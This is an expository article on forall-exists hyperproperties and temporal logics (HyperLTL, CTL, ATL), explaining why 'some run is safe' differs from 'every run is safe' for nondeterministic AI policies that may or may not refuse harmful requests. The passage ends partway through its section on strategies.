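# Forall-exists hyperproperties and nondeterministic AI policies: requiring that a safe behaviour exists

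## What is the difference between "every run is safe" and "some run is safe"?

A forall-exists hyperproperty is a requirement that, for every run of a computer system, there is a run of the same system that has a stated relation to it. A run is one complete execution. Requirements of this form come from computer security, where they express that an outsider cannot work out a secret from a program's public behaviour. They also fit some demands people make of AI systems, such as that an assistant can refuse a harmful request or that a driverless car always has a way to stop safely.

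Both demands require a run to be possible, whether or not it takes place. Most safety requirements instead apply to every run, so a single collision with a pedestrian violates "the car never hits a pedestrian". "The car can always stop safely" depends on everything the car could do. A journey without a stop doesn't violate it, since the car may have been able to stop safely throughout.

### Runs, systems and trace properties

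In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) modelled a run as an infinite sequence of states, in which each state results from one step in the state before. If a program terminates, they repeat its final state for ever, so that all runs have the same form. What counts as a state depends on the system. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) study an agent built on a language model and use its context as the state. The context consists of the original input followed by the outputs of the programs that the agent has run so far, and a run is a sequence of contexts. In each round, the agent reads the context and either halts or requests another program, whose output is then added to the context.

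In this theory, a system is the set of all runs that can occur. One program has many runs because its inputs vary and it may leave some choices open. Two programs with the same runs count as the same system, even if their source code or network weights differ.

The literature often calls a run a trace. A trace property is a requirement that each run meets or fails on its own. Formally, it is a set A of acceptable runs, and a system whose set of runs is M has the property when M ⊆ A, that is, when all its runs are acceptable. For example, a ban on writing to the network after reading a file is a trace property, because one can check a run for a write that follows a read without considering any other run.

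A safety property is a trace property that forbids some "bad thing". Under Alpern and Schneider's definition, any run that violates the property has a finite beginning with no acceptable continuation. The bad thing need not be harmful. Serving requests in order of arrival is a safety property, for example, and the bad thing is serving a later request before an earlier one. A liveness property requires that some "good thing" eventually happens, such as termination or an answer to every request. By definition, every finite beginning has at least one acceptable continuation. Alpern and Schneider proved that any trace property can be split into a safety property and a liveness property, such that a run is acceptable exactly when it meets both. For instance, total correctness of a program combines the safety property "it never stops with a wrong result" with the liveness property "it stops".

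The "at least one continuation" in the definition of liveness differs from the "some run" in a requirement like "the car can always stop safely". The continuation may be any sequence of states, including one the system can never produce. The system has the liveness property only if the good thing happens on every one of its runs. For example, a program that can terminate but sometimes loops forever does not satisfy termination.

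### Hyperproperties and their origin in computer security

Some requirements make no sense for a single run. Wayne's *Hypermodeling Hyperproperties* compares two promises about a server's response time. One slow run refutes the promise that the maximum is ten milliseconds, but refuting the promise that the average is ten milliseconds requires looking at all the runs, because the slow one could be an outlier.

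*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general definition of such requirements. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs. Since a system is a set of runs, a hyperproperty is a collection C of permitted systems, and a system M satisfies it when M ∈ C. This differs from a trace property A, which is a set of acceptable runs and is satisfied when M ⊆ A, because membership in C depends on the system as a whole. Every trace property A is equivalent to the hyperproperty containing all subsets of A, so hyperproperties can express everything that trace properties can.

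Clarkson and Schneider give the example of requiring that, from every initial state, some run terminates, though other runs need not. This is a simple "some run" requirement. The nearest trace property would require every run to terminate, which would rule out systems that the original requirement permits.

The word "hyperproperty" dates from 2008, but Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, points out that many fields had studied such requirements long before. In computer security the first example was noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982. SRI, the research institute where computer scientists developed the theory, explains that one part of a system is noninterfering with another if nothing it does can influence the outputs that the other part receives afterwards. Wayne illustrates a breach with a social network. Alice hides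 her list of friends, but a page listing the mutual friends of Alice and Eve shows Bob's name. Any visitor to that page learns that Bob is on Alice's hidden list without opening it.

Clarkson and Schneider state noninterference as a requirement on runs: for every run t of the system, the system also has a run t′ that contains no secret commands and has exactly the same public events as t. An observer who sees only public events can then never rule out that nobody issued a secret command. Inspecting t alone cannot show whether t is acceptable, because that depends on whether the system also contains such a t′. The run t′ is called the witness run.

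Goguen and Meseguer assumed deterministic machines. Once the secret commands are removed, such a machine can respond to the remaining ones in only one way, so the check only compares two runs and the existential quantifier adds little. The quantifier starts to matter when the system can respond to the same inputs in several ways. For that case, McCullough proposed generalized noninterference in 1988, which requires that for any two runs there is a third with the secret inputs of one and the public events of the other. McLean, in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, observed that "possibilistic" security properties, which concern what could have happened, lie outside Alpern and Schneider's classification into safety and liveness. The theory of hyperproperties covers them, but it is less developed than that of trace properties. Barthe (2026), in *Formalization of Security*, writes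 that many security properties are hyperproperties, but finds relatively few formalizations of them in proof assistants, the programs that check mathematical proofs.

### Policies that leave a choice open

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Milani Fard and Pineau (2014), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, distinguish policies by what they assign to a situation:

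- A deterministic policy assigns a single action.
- A stochastic policy assigns a probability distribution over actions, from which the system draws.
- A nondeterministic policy assigns a non-empty set of permitted actions and attaches no probabilities to them.

Milani Fard and Pineau introduced nondeterministic policies for decision support in medicine. They proposed that software should offer a doctor several treatments with nearly equal expected results. The doctor then chooses, perhaps using information the software lacks, such as how the patient feels about a side effect. Since the software has no probabilities for the doctor's choice, they judge a nondeterministic policy by the worst choices it allows.

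In everyday speech, "nondeterministic" and "stochastic" are near synonyms, but a nondeterministic description of a policy lists the actions that can occur without saying how likely they are. Language models are usually stochastic, as Franco and Gershenson note, because they sample each token (a word or piece of a word) from a distribution. We can still describe them as nondeterministic by leaving out the probabilities. Clarkson and Schneider consider this abstraction useful when the exact probabilities are unknown, and Nagasamudram, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Forall-Exists Relational Verification by Filtering to Forall-Forall*, also use nondeterminism to represent unknown inputs or approximate randomization. However, the abstraction gives the same description to an assistant that refuses 99 times in 100 and an assistant that refuses once in a million.

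### Five policies and four requirements

Suppose an assistant can receive three requests. H1 and H2 are harmful (H1 might ask for a phishing email and H2 for a way to poison someone), and B is benign. The assistant either refuses or helps, and then the run ends. A run is therefore a pair such as (H1, refuse), and there are six possible runs. Each policy below has at least one run for every request.

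The four possible requirements below follow the style of HyperLTL, a logic that places quantifiers over runs in front of a formula about how those runs unfold over time. The quantifier ∀π means "for every run π of the system", and ∃π′ means "there is a run π′ of the system". The predicate harmful(π) means that the request on π is H1 or H2, benign(π) means that it is B, and same(π, π′) means that both runs have the same request.

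| | In words | In quantifier notation | Trace property? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every run on a harmful request refuses | ∀π. harmful(π) → refuse(π) | Yes |
| 2 | Some run refuses | ∃π. refuse(π) | No |
| 3 | For every run on a harmful request, some run on the same request refuses | ∀π ∃π′. harmful(π) → (same(π, π′) ∧ refuse(π′)) | No |
| 4 | For every run on B, some run on B helps | ∀π ∃π′. benign(π) → (same(π, π′) ∧ help(π′)) | No |

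The five policies fare as follows.

| Policy | On H1 | On H2 | On B | Req. 1 | Req. 2 | Req. 3 | Req. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | refuse or help | refuse or help | help | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| Q | help | help | help | fails | fails | fails | passes |
| S | refuse | refuse | help | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| T | refuse | help | help | fails | passes | fails | passes |
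| R | refuse | refuse | refuse | passes | passes | passes | fails |

P fails requirement 1 because (H1, help) is one of its runs. It passes requirement 3 because that run has the witness (H1, refuse), and (H2, help) has the witness (H2, refuse). T shows why the words "on the same request" are needed. It passes requirement 2 by refusing H1, but it fails requirement 3 because it never refuses H2, so its run (H2, help) has no witness. Requirement 2 is so weak that a policy could pass it by helping with both harmful requests and refusing only the benign one.

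For these policies, requirement 1 implies requirement 3, because a run that refuses can serve as its own witness. Requirement 3 implies requirement 2, because every harmful request has at least one run. Neither implication holds in reverse, as P and T show. Requirement 4 rules out R, which meets the other three requirements by refusing everything but is useless.

Only P leaves a choice open, and only P gets different verdicts on requirements 1 and 3. "Every run is safe" and "some run is safe" can differ only when a system can do more than one thing in the same situation. If a policy has exactly one run for each request, the only possible witness for a run is the run itself, so "some run on this request refuses" and "every run on this request refuses" are equivalent.

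Requirement 3 is not a trace property. If it were, there would be a set A of acceptable runs, and a system would pass exactly when all its runs were in A. P passes, so all five of its runs would be in A. Q consists of three of those runs, (H1, help), (H2, help) and (B, help), so Q would also have to pass, but it fails. The same comparison shows that requirement 2 is not a trace property. Requirement 4 is not one either, because a policy that permits both answers to B passes, but the runs that remain after removing (B, help) fail. Removing runs cannot make a system fail requirement 1, because it cannot introduce a run that helps with harm. Requirement 1 is also a safety property, where the bad thing is the help itself. Requirements 2 to 4 cannot be safety properties, since every safety property is a trace property.

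Requirement 3 is a poor substitute for requirement 1 if the goal is to prevent harm. P could help with every harmful request it ever receives and still meet requirement 3. The requirement only keeps refusal among the permitted actions, which has some value when a person or another program makes the final choice, as the doctor does in Milani Fard and Pineau's scheme. A supervisor who always picks refusal from what P permits on H1 and H2 turns P into S, but can't do the same with Q because Q doesn't offer refusal. If the supervisor always picks help instead, P turns into Q.

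## Can a safety property demand that a safe behaviour exists?

A safety property alone cannot require that a safe behaviour exists. Removing runs from a system preserves its safety properties, but removing even one run can violate a requirement that a safe run exists. In the earlier example, policy P can refuse both harmful requests, and removing those two refusals gives Q, which always helps. Q therefore has every safety property that P has, but P meets requirement 3 and Q doesn't. A safety property can replace the requirement only under an extra assumption about either the options that the system records or a model of its behaviour.

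### Which requirements survive the loss of runs

Programmers often start with a loose specification and settle its open choices step by step. In Clarkson and Schneider's definition, one specification refines another if it permits only behaviours that the other also permits, so for sets of runs, M′ refines M when M′ ⊆ M. A hyperproperty C is subset-closed if refinement never breaks it, meaning that if M ∈ C and M′ ⊆ M, then M′ ∈ C.

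Every trace property A is subset-closed, because if M′ ⊆ M and M ⊆ A, then M′ ⊆ A. This includes all safety properties, but also liveness properties such as termination, so a subset-closed requirement need not be a safety property.

Hypersafety extends the idea of a "bad thing" to several runs at once. An example is the requirement that the assistant always gives the same answer to the same request. P violates this requirement because P sometimes refuses H1 and sometimes helps. Neither run is bad by itself, but the pair is, and adding more runs could not make P consistent.

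The general definition uses observations, which are finite sets of finite beginnings of runs. A tester could collect one by starting the system several times and stopping it each time. O ≤ M means that every beginning in the observation O is the beginning of some run of M. C is hypersafety if every system M outside C has an observation O ≤ M such that no system M′ in C satisfies O ≤ M′. For the consistency requirement, O contains the two runs (H1, refuse) and (H1, help).

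Two runs are always enough to refute consistency, so it is a 2-safety property. Clarkson and Schneider also describe a system that splits a secret into k shares and must never output all of them, even over several runs. Refuting this requirement can take k runs, one per share, so it is k-safety. If the number of shares has no upper limit, the requirement is still hypersafety, but no fixed number of runs is always enough to refute it.

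Clarkson and Schneider prove that every hypersafety requirement is subset-closed. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose C is hypersafety, M is in C, and M′ ⊆ M is not.
2. Since M′ is outside C, there is an observation O ≤ M′ that rules out membership in C for every system M″ with O ≤ M″.
3. Each beginning in O belongs to a run of M′. All runs of M′ are also runs of M, so O ≤ M.
4. M is therefore outside C, which contradicts step 1.

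In other words, anything a tester could observe in the smaller system was already there to observe in the larger one.

Requirement 3 fails this test because P meets it but Q, which has only some of P's runs, does not. The requirement is therefore not subset-closed, so it is neither a safety property nor a hypersafety property. Some deletions don't break the requirement. For example, S, which is P without the help on H1 and H2, still meets it. Q fails because it lacks a run that the requirement needs. It contains no bad thing, since P has all of Q's runs and meets the requirement.

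*Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (2018), a paper on secure compilers, makes a small hyperproperty subset-closed by also permitting every subset of each system it permits. Repairing requirement 3 this way would make it permit every policy, because the policy that allows both answers to all three requests meets requirement 3, and every other policy is a subset of that one.

### How a learned policy can lose its safe run

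Refinement can make a system leak a secret, even though it only settles choices that the specification left open. Clarkson and Schneider give an example in which a system outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, and nothing determines which. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. One refinement of this system always outputs the secret bit. Every run of the refined system is also a run of the original, but the outputs now reveal the secret. Compilers raise the same problem. According to *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation* (2019), a compiler whose output refines the source program preserves all subset-closed hyperproperties. That guarantee does not extend to a requirement like number 3.

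For AI policies, the decoding setting can cause narrowing. Under greedy decoding, a language model always picks the most probable next token, which leaves roughly one run per prompt. If the model sometimes refused a request and sometimes complied, only one of those answers remains. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures (settings for how random the sampling is) and five random seeds. Another language model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. The label varied on 18 to 28% of prompts, depending on the model. One request for harmful instructions drew 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 compliant ones. If greedy decoding produced a partial or compliant answer to that prompt, the refusals would be lost.

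At the highest temperature, the label varied between seeds on 13 to 24% of prompts, compared with 5 to 12% under greedy decoding. Larsen attributes the variation under greedy decoding to hardware rounding differences and errors by the labelling model. These percentages are upper limits on how often the samples for a prompt included both refusal and compliance, because a change from refusal to a partial answer also counts.

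Further training can also remove runs, though it can add others, so it is not pure refinement. The evidence comes mostly from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. Here the witness run is a correct solution. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) compares six trained models with the base models they started from. The trained models could still solve about 93 to 99% of the questions that their base models could solve, and they lost more questions than they gained. On a task about counting legs, one trained model solved 28% of questions on the first attempt and its base model solved 4%. After 1,024 attempts per question, the base model had solved 40% and the trained model 30%. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same reversal in a smaller test on 30 mathematics problems. Training raised the success rate for single attempts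 by 2.1 percentage points, but the base model solved more problems with 64 attempts.

A solution that never turns up in 1,024 attempts may still be possible, so these results show that runs became very rare, not that they disappeared. The experiments did not measure refusals, but they do show that a model's usual performance can improve while some of its rarer runs become harder to find. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) distinguishes this effect from forgetting. Tests for forgetting measure whether a model still performs well on a task it has learned, whereas this paper examines whether successful runs on a future task can still be found before the model is trained for it. A developer who relies on the existence of a safe run would similarly have to look for that run again after each stage of training.

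An action filter deliberately narrows a policy. For example, a filter that blocks all outgoing messages to stop an agent from leaking data also stops it from writing to a person for help. If a filter only deletes options, it cannot break any trace property, so checks that cover only trace properties will not detect this loss.

### Hyperliveness

Requirement 3 belongs to the class that Clarkson and Schneider call hyperliveness. A hyperproperty C is hyperliveness if every observation O can be extended to a system M ∈ C, where O ≤ M means that M extends O.

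Requirement 3 qualifies because any observation can be extended to a system that satisfies it. We complete the observation's unfinished runs with any answer, then add a refusing run for each harmful request that occurs in it. Each added run is a witness for itself and for every other run on the same request. For example, the observation {(H1, help), (H2, help)} gains the runs (H1, refuse) and (H2, refuse). Adding (B, help), so that every request has a run, gives P. So no finite record of runs can refute requirement 3. However, the extended system need not be the one under study, and Q still has no refusal even though its runs could have belonged to P.

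Clarkson and Schneider's own example requires that, from every initial state, at least one run terminates. This is hyperliveness because one can extend any observation with terminating runs. Citing a 1980 result by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, they add that no liveness property is equivalent to it. They also prove that all "possibilistic" security policies, including generalized noninterference, are hyperliveness, because adding the missing runs always repairs a violation. Some hyperliveness requirements don't concern whether a single safe run exists. For example, a limit on the average response time is hyperliveness because enough quick responses can bring any average down.

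The only hyperproperty that is both hypersafety and hyperliveness is the one that every system satisfies. Since Q fails requirement 3, this gives a second proof that the requirement is not hypersafety.

### Why the quantifiers do not settle the class

A requirement of the form "for every run there is a run" can be plain safety rather than hyperliveness, because "forall-exists" describes only how the requirement is written. For instance, ∀π ∃π′. same(π, π′) ∧ (harmful(π) → refuse(π)) is equivalent to requirement 1. Any run can serve as its own π′, so the existential quantifier adds no constraint.

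Beutner, Carral and colleagues (2022), in *Deciding Hyperproperties Combined with Functional Specifications*, prove that any forall-exists formula that expresses hypersafety has an equivalent formula with only "for all" quantifiers. The argument is short when there is one quantifier of each kind. Suppose ∀π ∃π′. φ(π, π′) is hypersafety and a system satisfies it. If we delete every run except one, t, the formula still holds, because deleting runs cannot violate a hypersafety property. The only possible witness is now t itself, so φ(t, t) must be true. Since t could have been any run, the original system satisfies ∀π. φ(π, π). Conversely, any system that satisfies ∀π. φ(π, π) satisfies the original formula, with each run as its own witness.

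Applied to requirement 3, this replaces π′ with π and gives harmful(π) → (same(π, π) ∧ refuse(π)). Every run has the same request as itself, so this is requirement 1. If requirement 3 were hypersafety, the two requirements would be equivalent, but P shows that they aren't. The argument uses only the subset closure of hypersafety, so an existential quantifier over runs adds something only if removing runs can violate the requirement.

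Other forall-exists formulas combine the two classes. For example, a single formula can require that the assistant can refuse H1 and never helps with H2. This property is neither hyperliveness, because nothing can repair a run that helps with H2, nor hypersafety, because deleting the refusals of H1 can break it.

A requirement's class also depends on which systems we allow. Clarkson and Schneider show that the original form of noninterference is hypersafety if only deterministic machines count as systems. The same restriction would change the class of requirement 3. If every policy had exactly one answer to each request, the run (H1, help) alone would be enough to refute the requirement, because the policy could not also refuse H1.

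No general procedure can sort formulas into these classes. Beutner and colleagues prove that deciding whether a HyperLTL formula expresses hypersafety is harder than the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. They and Finkbeiner therefore use a different notion, "temporal safety", which depends only on the part of the formula after the quantifiers. In requirement 3, that part compares the requests and checks one answer, so any violation shows in a finite part of the two runs. Requirement 3 is thus both "temporal safety" and hyperliveness, so readers of this literature have to check which sense of "safety" a paper uses.

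Every hyperproperty is nevertheless the intersection of a hypersafety and a hyperliveness requirement. Clarkson and Schneider prove this by constructing the two parts. For a hyperproperty C, the hypersafety part S contains every system for which each observation can be extended to some system in C. The hyperliveness part L contains the systems in C and all systems outside S. Every system in C belongs to S, so S ∩ L is C.

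For the mixed requirement above, S is "the assistant never helps with H2". For requirement 3, S contains every system, because any observation can be extended by adding refusals. The hypersafety part of requirement 3 therefore rules out no system.

### Two ways to use a safety property after all

One way for a safety property to demand that a safe behaviour exists is to make the available options part of the state. Lamport (1998), in *Proving Possibility Properties*, points out that "it is always possible for this action to occur" means only that the action is always enabled, which is a safety property. An action is enabled in a state if the specification allows a step of that kind from there. This depends only on the state and the definition of the action, not on any other run. If the action ever stops being enabled, the property is violated at that step, and nothing later can undo the violation.

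Suppose the assistant records a menu of permitted answers before it gives one. A run of P might then be (H1, menu: refuse or help, help). "The menu for a harmful request always includes refusal" is a safety property. If we delete every run in which the assistant refuses, the property still holds, as it must, because refusal is on the menu in every remaining run. But the assistant no longer refuses in any of them.

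This method therefore requires trusting the menu. If a person chooses from the menu and ordinary code carries out the choice, an engineer can inspect that code. Trust is harder to justify when a language model reads a list of tools in its context. The list shows which requests the surrounding software would carry out, but the model might never make some of them.

The other way needs a model of the system's possible steps to compute the set W of all states from which a safe outcome is reachable. It then requires the system never to leave W. This requirement is an invariant, a condition that must hold in every reachable state, and invariants are safety properties. In a finite model, one can compute W by starting with the states in which the safe outcome has occurred and repeatedly adding every state that has a step into the set, until there are none left to add.

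A robot moves along a corridor with a charging dock at one end. Each metre of movement uses one unit of charge, and standing still uses none. W first contains the states in which the robot is at the dock. The next round adds those in which it is one metre away with at least one unit of charge, then those at two metres with at least two units, and so on. "The robot can always return to the dock" becomes "the robot's charge in units is never less than its distance in metres". One can check this along a single run without considering what else the robot could have done. A robot that meets this condition need never return, since it may stand still in the corridor for ever.

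This method relies on an accurate model. If the wheels slip and a metre uses two units, the robot can satisfy the invariant and still be stranded. The model may also include steps that the robot can physically take but its control policy never does, such as turning round. If W is to describe what the policy permits, someone must compute it from the policy's steps and recompute it whenever the policy changes.

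That dependence explains why the method doesn't contradict the result about subset closure. *A Science of Concurrent Programs* (Lamport 2025) uses "P is always eventually possible", where P is any condition on a state, to mean that from every reachable state, some sequence of the program's steps leads to a state where P holds. Lamport stresses that this is not a property of runs. One can still write it as an invariant for a particular program, but the formula has to mention that program's steps, so it is a different formula for a narrower program.

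Lamport's 1998 paper also shows how to prove such a condition without computing W, by finding a strategy that uses only permitted steps and is bound to succeed from wherever it starts. In Lamport's example, two numbers x and y start at zero. Each step raises or lowers x by one or, if x is zero, may raise or lower y by one instead. A strategy that moves x to zero and then y to 17 proves that y = 17 is always reachable. The program need not follow this strategy. Since all the strategy's steps are permitted, a run that switches to it at any point is one of the program's runs, and that run is the witness.

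### Is it useful to know that a system might do something?

Lamport also made the best-known case against possibility claims. In a commentary on *Proving Possibility Properties*, he writes that nobody wants them as correctness properties, because nobody cares that a system might produce the right answer. People want to know that it never produces a wrong answer and that it eventually produces an answer. He gives the example of a bank customer withdrawing money from a cash machine. Requiring only that the withdrawal be possible is too weak, he argues, since a meteorite could hit the machine and release the cash. The customer wants to receive the money after pressing the right buttons, which is a requirement on every run. In his 2025 book, he adds that knowing something might be true of a system is almost useless in practice unless one knows how probable it is.

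Lamport nonetheless found a use for possibility claims after learning that Bob Kurshan regularly verified them with a model checker, a program that searches a model's runs for violations. Engineers reason about a mathematical model of the system, and the model can be wrong. If the customer in the model can never press the button, then "whenever the customer presses the button, the money comes out" is true only because the button is never pressed. Proving that the customer can press the button rules out this error.

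Wayne makes the same point in *Proving What's Possible* (2026), an issue of his newsletter Computer Things. A model checker may confirm that a worker process always leaves its "Retry" state even though the process never enters that state. Wayne's remedy is to run the checker on the claim that "Retry" never occurs and hope for a counterexample. Lamport recommends the same trick, partly because people are more likely to carry out an easy check. This check is weaker than a proof that the state is always reachable because, as Wayne notes, a counterexample shows a path from only one starting state, and there may be no path from the others.

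Lamport's objection is convincing against requirement 3 when the assistant makes its own choices, because a policy that could refuse but never does protects nobody. It is less convincing for secrecy, where the possibility of the witness run keeps an observer from being certain even if that run never takes place. His point about probability still applies, though, since an observer who knows that the witness run is extremely unlikely is nearly certain of the secret.

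If a supervisor makes the choice, Lamport's treatment of the cash machine applies. "The assistant can refuse" becomes "whenever the supervisor selects refusal, the assistant refuses". This is a trace property, so it survives any later narrowing of the policy. But it also holds trivially if the supervisor cannot select refusal, and a filter or software update could remove that option without violating the property. The possibility check therefore has to show that the supervisor can select refusal, and has to be repeated after each such change.

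## What can it mean that a policy "can" reach a safe option?

Checking that a supervisor can select refusal requires deciding when that option must be open and whether anyone else has to cooperate. Logicians write "can" in several ways that differ on these points, and the table lists five. F means "now or at some later point", and R stands for whatever relation the requirement states.

| What "can" means | Formula |
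|---|---|
| Some run reaches safety | ∃π. F safe(π) |
| For every run, some run on the same input reaches safety | ∀π ∃π′. same(π, π′) ∧ F safe(π′) |
| One fixed run serves for all the others | ∃π′ ∀π. R(π, π′) |
| From every point, safety is still reachable | AG EF safe |
| The policy has a strategy that secures safety whatever others do | ⟨⟨policy⟩⟩ F safe |

A system can satisfy one of these formulas and fail another, because the formulas differ in who chooses and what the chooser knows at the time.

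### HyperLTL

*Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) introduced HyperLTL, an extension of linear temporal logic (LTL), a standard logic for describing how a single run unfolds. LTL formulas combine labels, which are simple facts about a state, such as "refuse", using "and", "or", "not" and operators for time. X φ means that φ holds at the next step, F φ that it holds now or later, G φ that it holds from now on, and φ U ψ that ψ holds at some point and φ holds until then.

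HyperLTL adds quantifiers over runs at the front of the formula, and each label then carries the name of the run it describes. If h1 and h2 are labels for the two harmful requests in the earlier example, requirement 3 becomes:

∀π ∃π′. (h1(π) ∨ h2(π)) → ((h1(π) ↔ h1(π′)) ∧ (h2(π) ↔ h2(π′)) ∧ F refuse(π′))

The quantifiers apply from left to right, so the choice of π′ may depend on the whole of π, including its end. Once π and π′ are assigned runs, the rest is an ordinary LTL formula about the pair. Labels without a time operator describe the first state, where the request arrives.

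The time operators advance all the runs together, one step at a time, so a formula can treat runs as different even when an observer would call them the same. *HyperATL* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2022) gives the example of a program that keeps flipping its output, either directly or through a temporary variable, which takes longer. Every run shows the same alternation, but a formula that requires equal outputs at every step fails because the flips come at different times in different runs. Requirement 3 avoids this because it compares only the requests and lets the refusal come at any time.

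### One run for all the others

If we swap the quantifiers in requirement 3, a single refusing run must have the same request as every harmful run. No run contains both H1 and H2, so even policy S, which always refuses harmful requests, fails the swapped requirement. The exists-forall order therefore doesn't suit refusal, because the refusing run we need depends on the request.

The ∃∀ pattern suits claims about knowledge. *Second-Order Hyperproperties* (Beutner, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2023) considers an agent that observes only some of a system's variables. The agent knows that φ is true on a run if φ is true on every run that the agent cannot distinguish from it. "There is a run on which the agent knows φ" is then ∃π ∀π′. π ~ π′ → φ(π′), where π ~ π′ means that the two runs look the same to the agent. With "safe" as φ, the formula requires that the agent can reach a position where it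 knows it is safe. This is a stronger requirement than the existence of a safe run, because a run can be safe without the agent knowing it.

### From every point of every run

A HyperLTL formula fixes all its runs at the start. To require that an option stays open, it is more natural to choose a new continuation at each moment. Computation tree logic (CTL), which Edmund Clarke and E. Allen Emerson proposed in 1981, does this by treating the future as a tree. In CTL, A means "on every path from here", E means "on at least one path from here", G means "at every point" and F means "at some point". AG EF safe means that at every point of every run, at least one continuation reaches a safe state. Lamport calls this an "always possibly" property.

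The continuation starts from the current point, so it shares everything that has happened so far. If the assistant has received H1, every continuation is also a run on H1, so the formula doesn't need a clause requiring the same request.

CTL cannot compare the continuation with the run it branches off from, however. Clarkson and colleagues show that this is also true of CTL*, a more expressive version. When a formula introduces a second path, the first one drops out of consideration, so nothing later in the formula can refer to both. They therefore introduced HyperCTL* alongside HyperLTL. It gives each path a name, as HyperLTL does, but allows quantifiers anywhere in the formula, including after a time operator. In HyperCTL*, AG EF safe becomes:

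∀π. G ∃π′. F safe(π′)

Because ∃π′ comes after G, a new π′ is chosen at each step of π. In Finkbeiner's definition, π′ must agree with π up to that step. The formula can then also compare the two paths, for example by requiring that π′ reach safety while showing an observer the same outputs as π.

### Early commitment

Suppose an assistant receives a harmful request, sends a message a to acknowledge it, and then either refuses or complies. Consider two versions of this assistant:

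- The late chooser sends a and then picks refusal or compliance.
- The early chooser picks first and then sends a. It has two internal states in which it sends a, and it can only refuse from one of them and only comply from the other.

Both versions have exactly two runs, (start, a, refuse) and (start, a, comply). But if a supervisor sees the acknowledgement and wants the assistant to refuse, the late chooser can still do so, while the early chooser may already have committed to complying.

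The CTL formula AG (a → EF refuse) expresses the difference. It requires that whenever the assistant sends a, some continuation refuses. The late chooser satisfies it, while the early chooser violates it in the state that leads only to compliance. (Plain AG EF refuse would fail for both versions, because neither can refuse after it has complied.)

Both versions have the same set of runs, so a hyperproperty over these visible labels either permits both or rules out both. No HyperLTL formula distinguishes them, however many quantifiers it has. *The linear-hyper-branching spectrum of temporal logics* (Finkbeiner and Rabe, 2014) proves this for all pairs of systems with the same runs.

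They also prove that HyperCTL* cannot distinguish two bisimilar systems. Two systems are bisimilar if one can pair up their states so that paired states have the same labels and every step from one has a matching step from the other that leads to another pair. The two assistants are not bisimilar because the late chooser's only state with label a would have to pair with the early chooser's committed state, which has no step to match the refusal.

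In Finkbeiner and Rabe's example, committing early is the safer design. One process reads a secret bit, a second outputs 0 and a third outputs 1, and a scheduler decides the order in which they run. A scheduler that decides step by step can let the secret determine which output comes first, but one that must fix the whole order in advance cannot. The two designs have the same runs, so a HyperLTL formula that requires all runs to have the same output rejects the secure design along with the insecure one. HyperCTL* can express the intended requirement, which is that the output may depend on the scheduler's decision but not on the secret.

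### Recording more of the state

Clarkson and Schneider address this kind of example by pointing out that runs preserve the information about where a system branches if their states are rich enough. They leave open what a state contains. For a system whose steps carry labels, they record the internal state and the label at each point of a run. This lets them treat security definitions based on bisimulation as hyperproperties, although the security researchers Focardi and Gorrieri had found such definitions more expressive than those based on runs. Clarkson and Schneider attribute the difference to what a state records, and note that their construction would not work if runs contained only the labels.

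To apply this to the two assistants, we can call the late chooser's middle state m and the early chooser's two middle states r and c. The late chooser now has the runs (start, m, refuse) and (start, m, comply), and the early chooser has (start, r, refuse) and (start, c, comply). The sets differ, and a HyperLTL formula can separate them:

∀π ∃π′. X (state(π) = state(π′) ∧ X refuse(π′))

The formula requires that, for every run, some run is in the same internal state after one step and refuses in the next. The late chooser satisfies it because its refusing run is a witness for both its runs, but the early chooser does not, because its run through c has no witness. HyperLTL cannot choose a new run at each moment, so for longer runs one can give the formula a separate witness for each internal state, provided there are finitely many.

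The reply is correct, but someone has to know which internal facts to record. For example, a language model may write private reasoning before it sends a message. If the reasoning ends with a decision to comply and the model always follows such decisions, the model is an early chooser. A log of its messages to the user doesn't show this, but a log of its whole context, including the reasoning, does. Apart from fresh randomness, the model's next token depends only on its context, so the commitment can't be stored anywhere else in the model. An agent may also keep files or hand work to other programs, and the log would have to include those too.

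### Hindsight

Early commitment can make a requirement over visible runs too weak because the runs leave out part of the state. A forall-exists requirement can also be too weak when the runs record everything. Suppose a policy must stand in front of the left or the right of two doors. The environment then opens one of the doors, and the policy is safe if it chose that one. There are four runs:

- (choose left, left opens), which is safe
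- (choose left, right opens), which is unsafe
- (choose right, left opens), which is unsafe
- (choose right, right opens), which is safe

For every run, there is a run with the same open door and the right choice. The witness for (choose left, right opens), for example, is (choose right, right opens). The system therefore satisfies:

∀π ∃π′. same_door(π, π′) ∧ safe(π′)

Yet the policy cannot guarantee its safety, because whichever side it chooses, the environment can open the other door. The formula lets us choose π′ after seeing all of π, including which door opened, but the policy must choose before the door opens.

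AG EF doesn't solve this problem. Until a door opens, some continuation always ends safely, because the environment may open the door that the policy chose. That continuation is enough to satisfy EF, even though it depends on which door the environment opens.

Beutner and Finkbeiner give a similar example from computer security. A scheduler hands each secret input to one of two subprograms. One leaks information when the input is odd, and the other when it is even. The system satisfies generalized noninterference because, for any complete sequence of inputs, there is a run in which the scheduler always picks the subprogram that doesn't leak. But a real scheduler has to pick before it sees the next input, so it cannot avoid leaks.

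### Strategies

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced in 1997, describes what an agent can bring about when others also act. It models a system as a game in which the players' moves together determine the next state. A strategy is a rule that gives a player's next move for each history so far, so it cannot depend on what happens later. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ φ means that the players in the group A have strategies that make φ hold on every resulting run, whatever the other players do.

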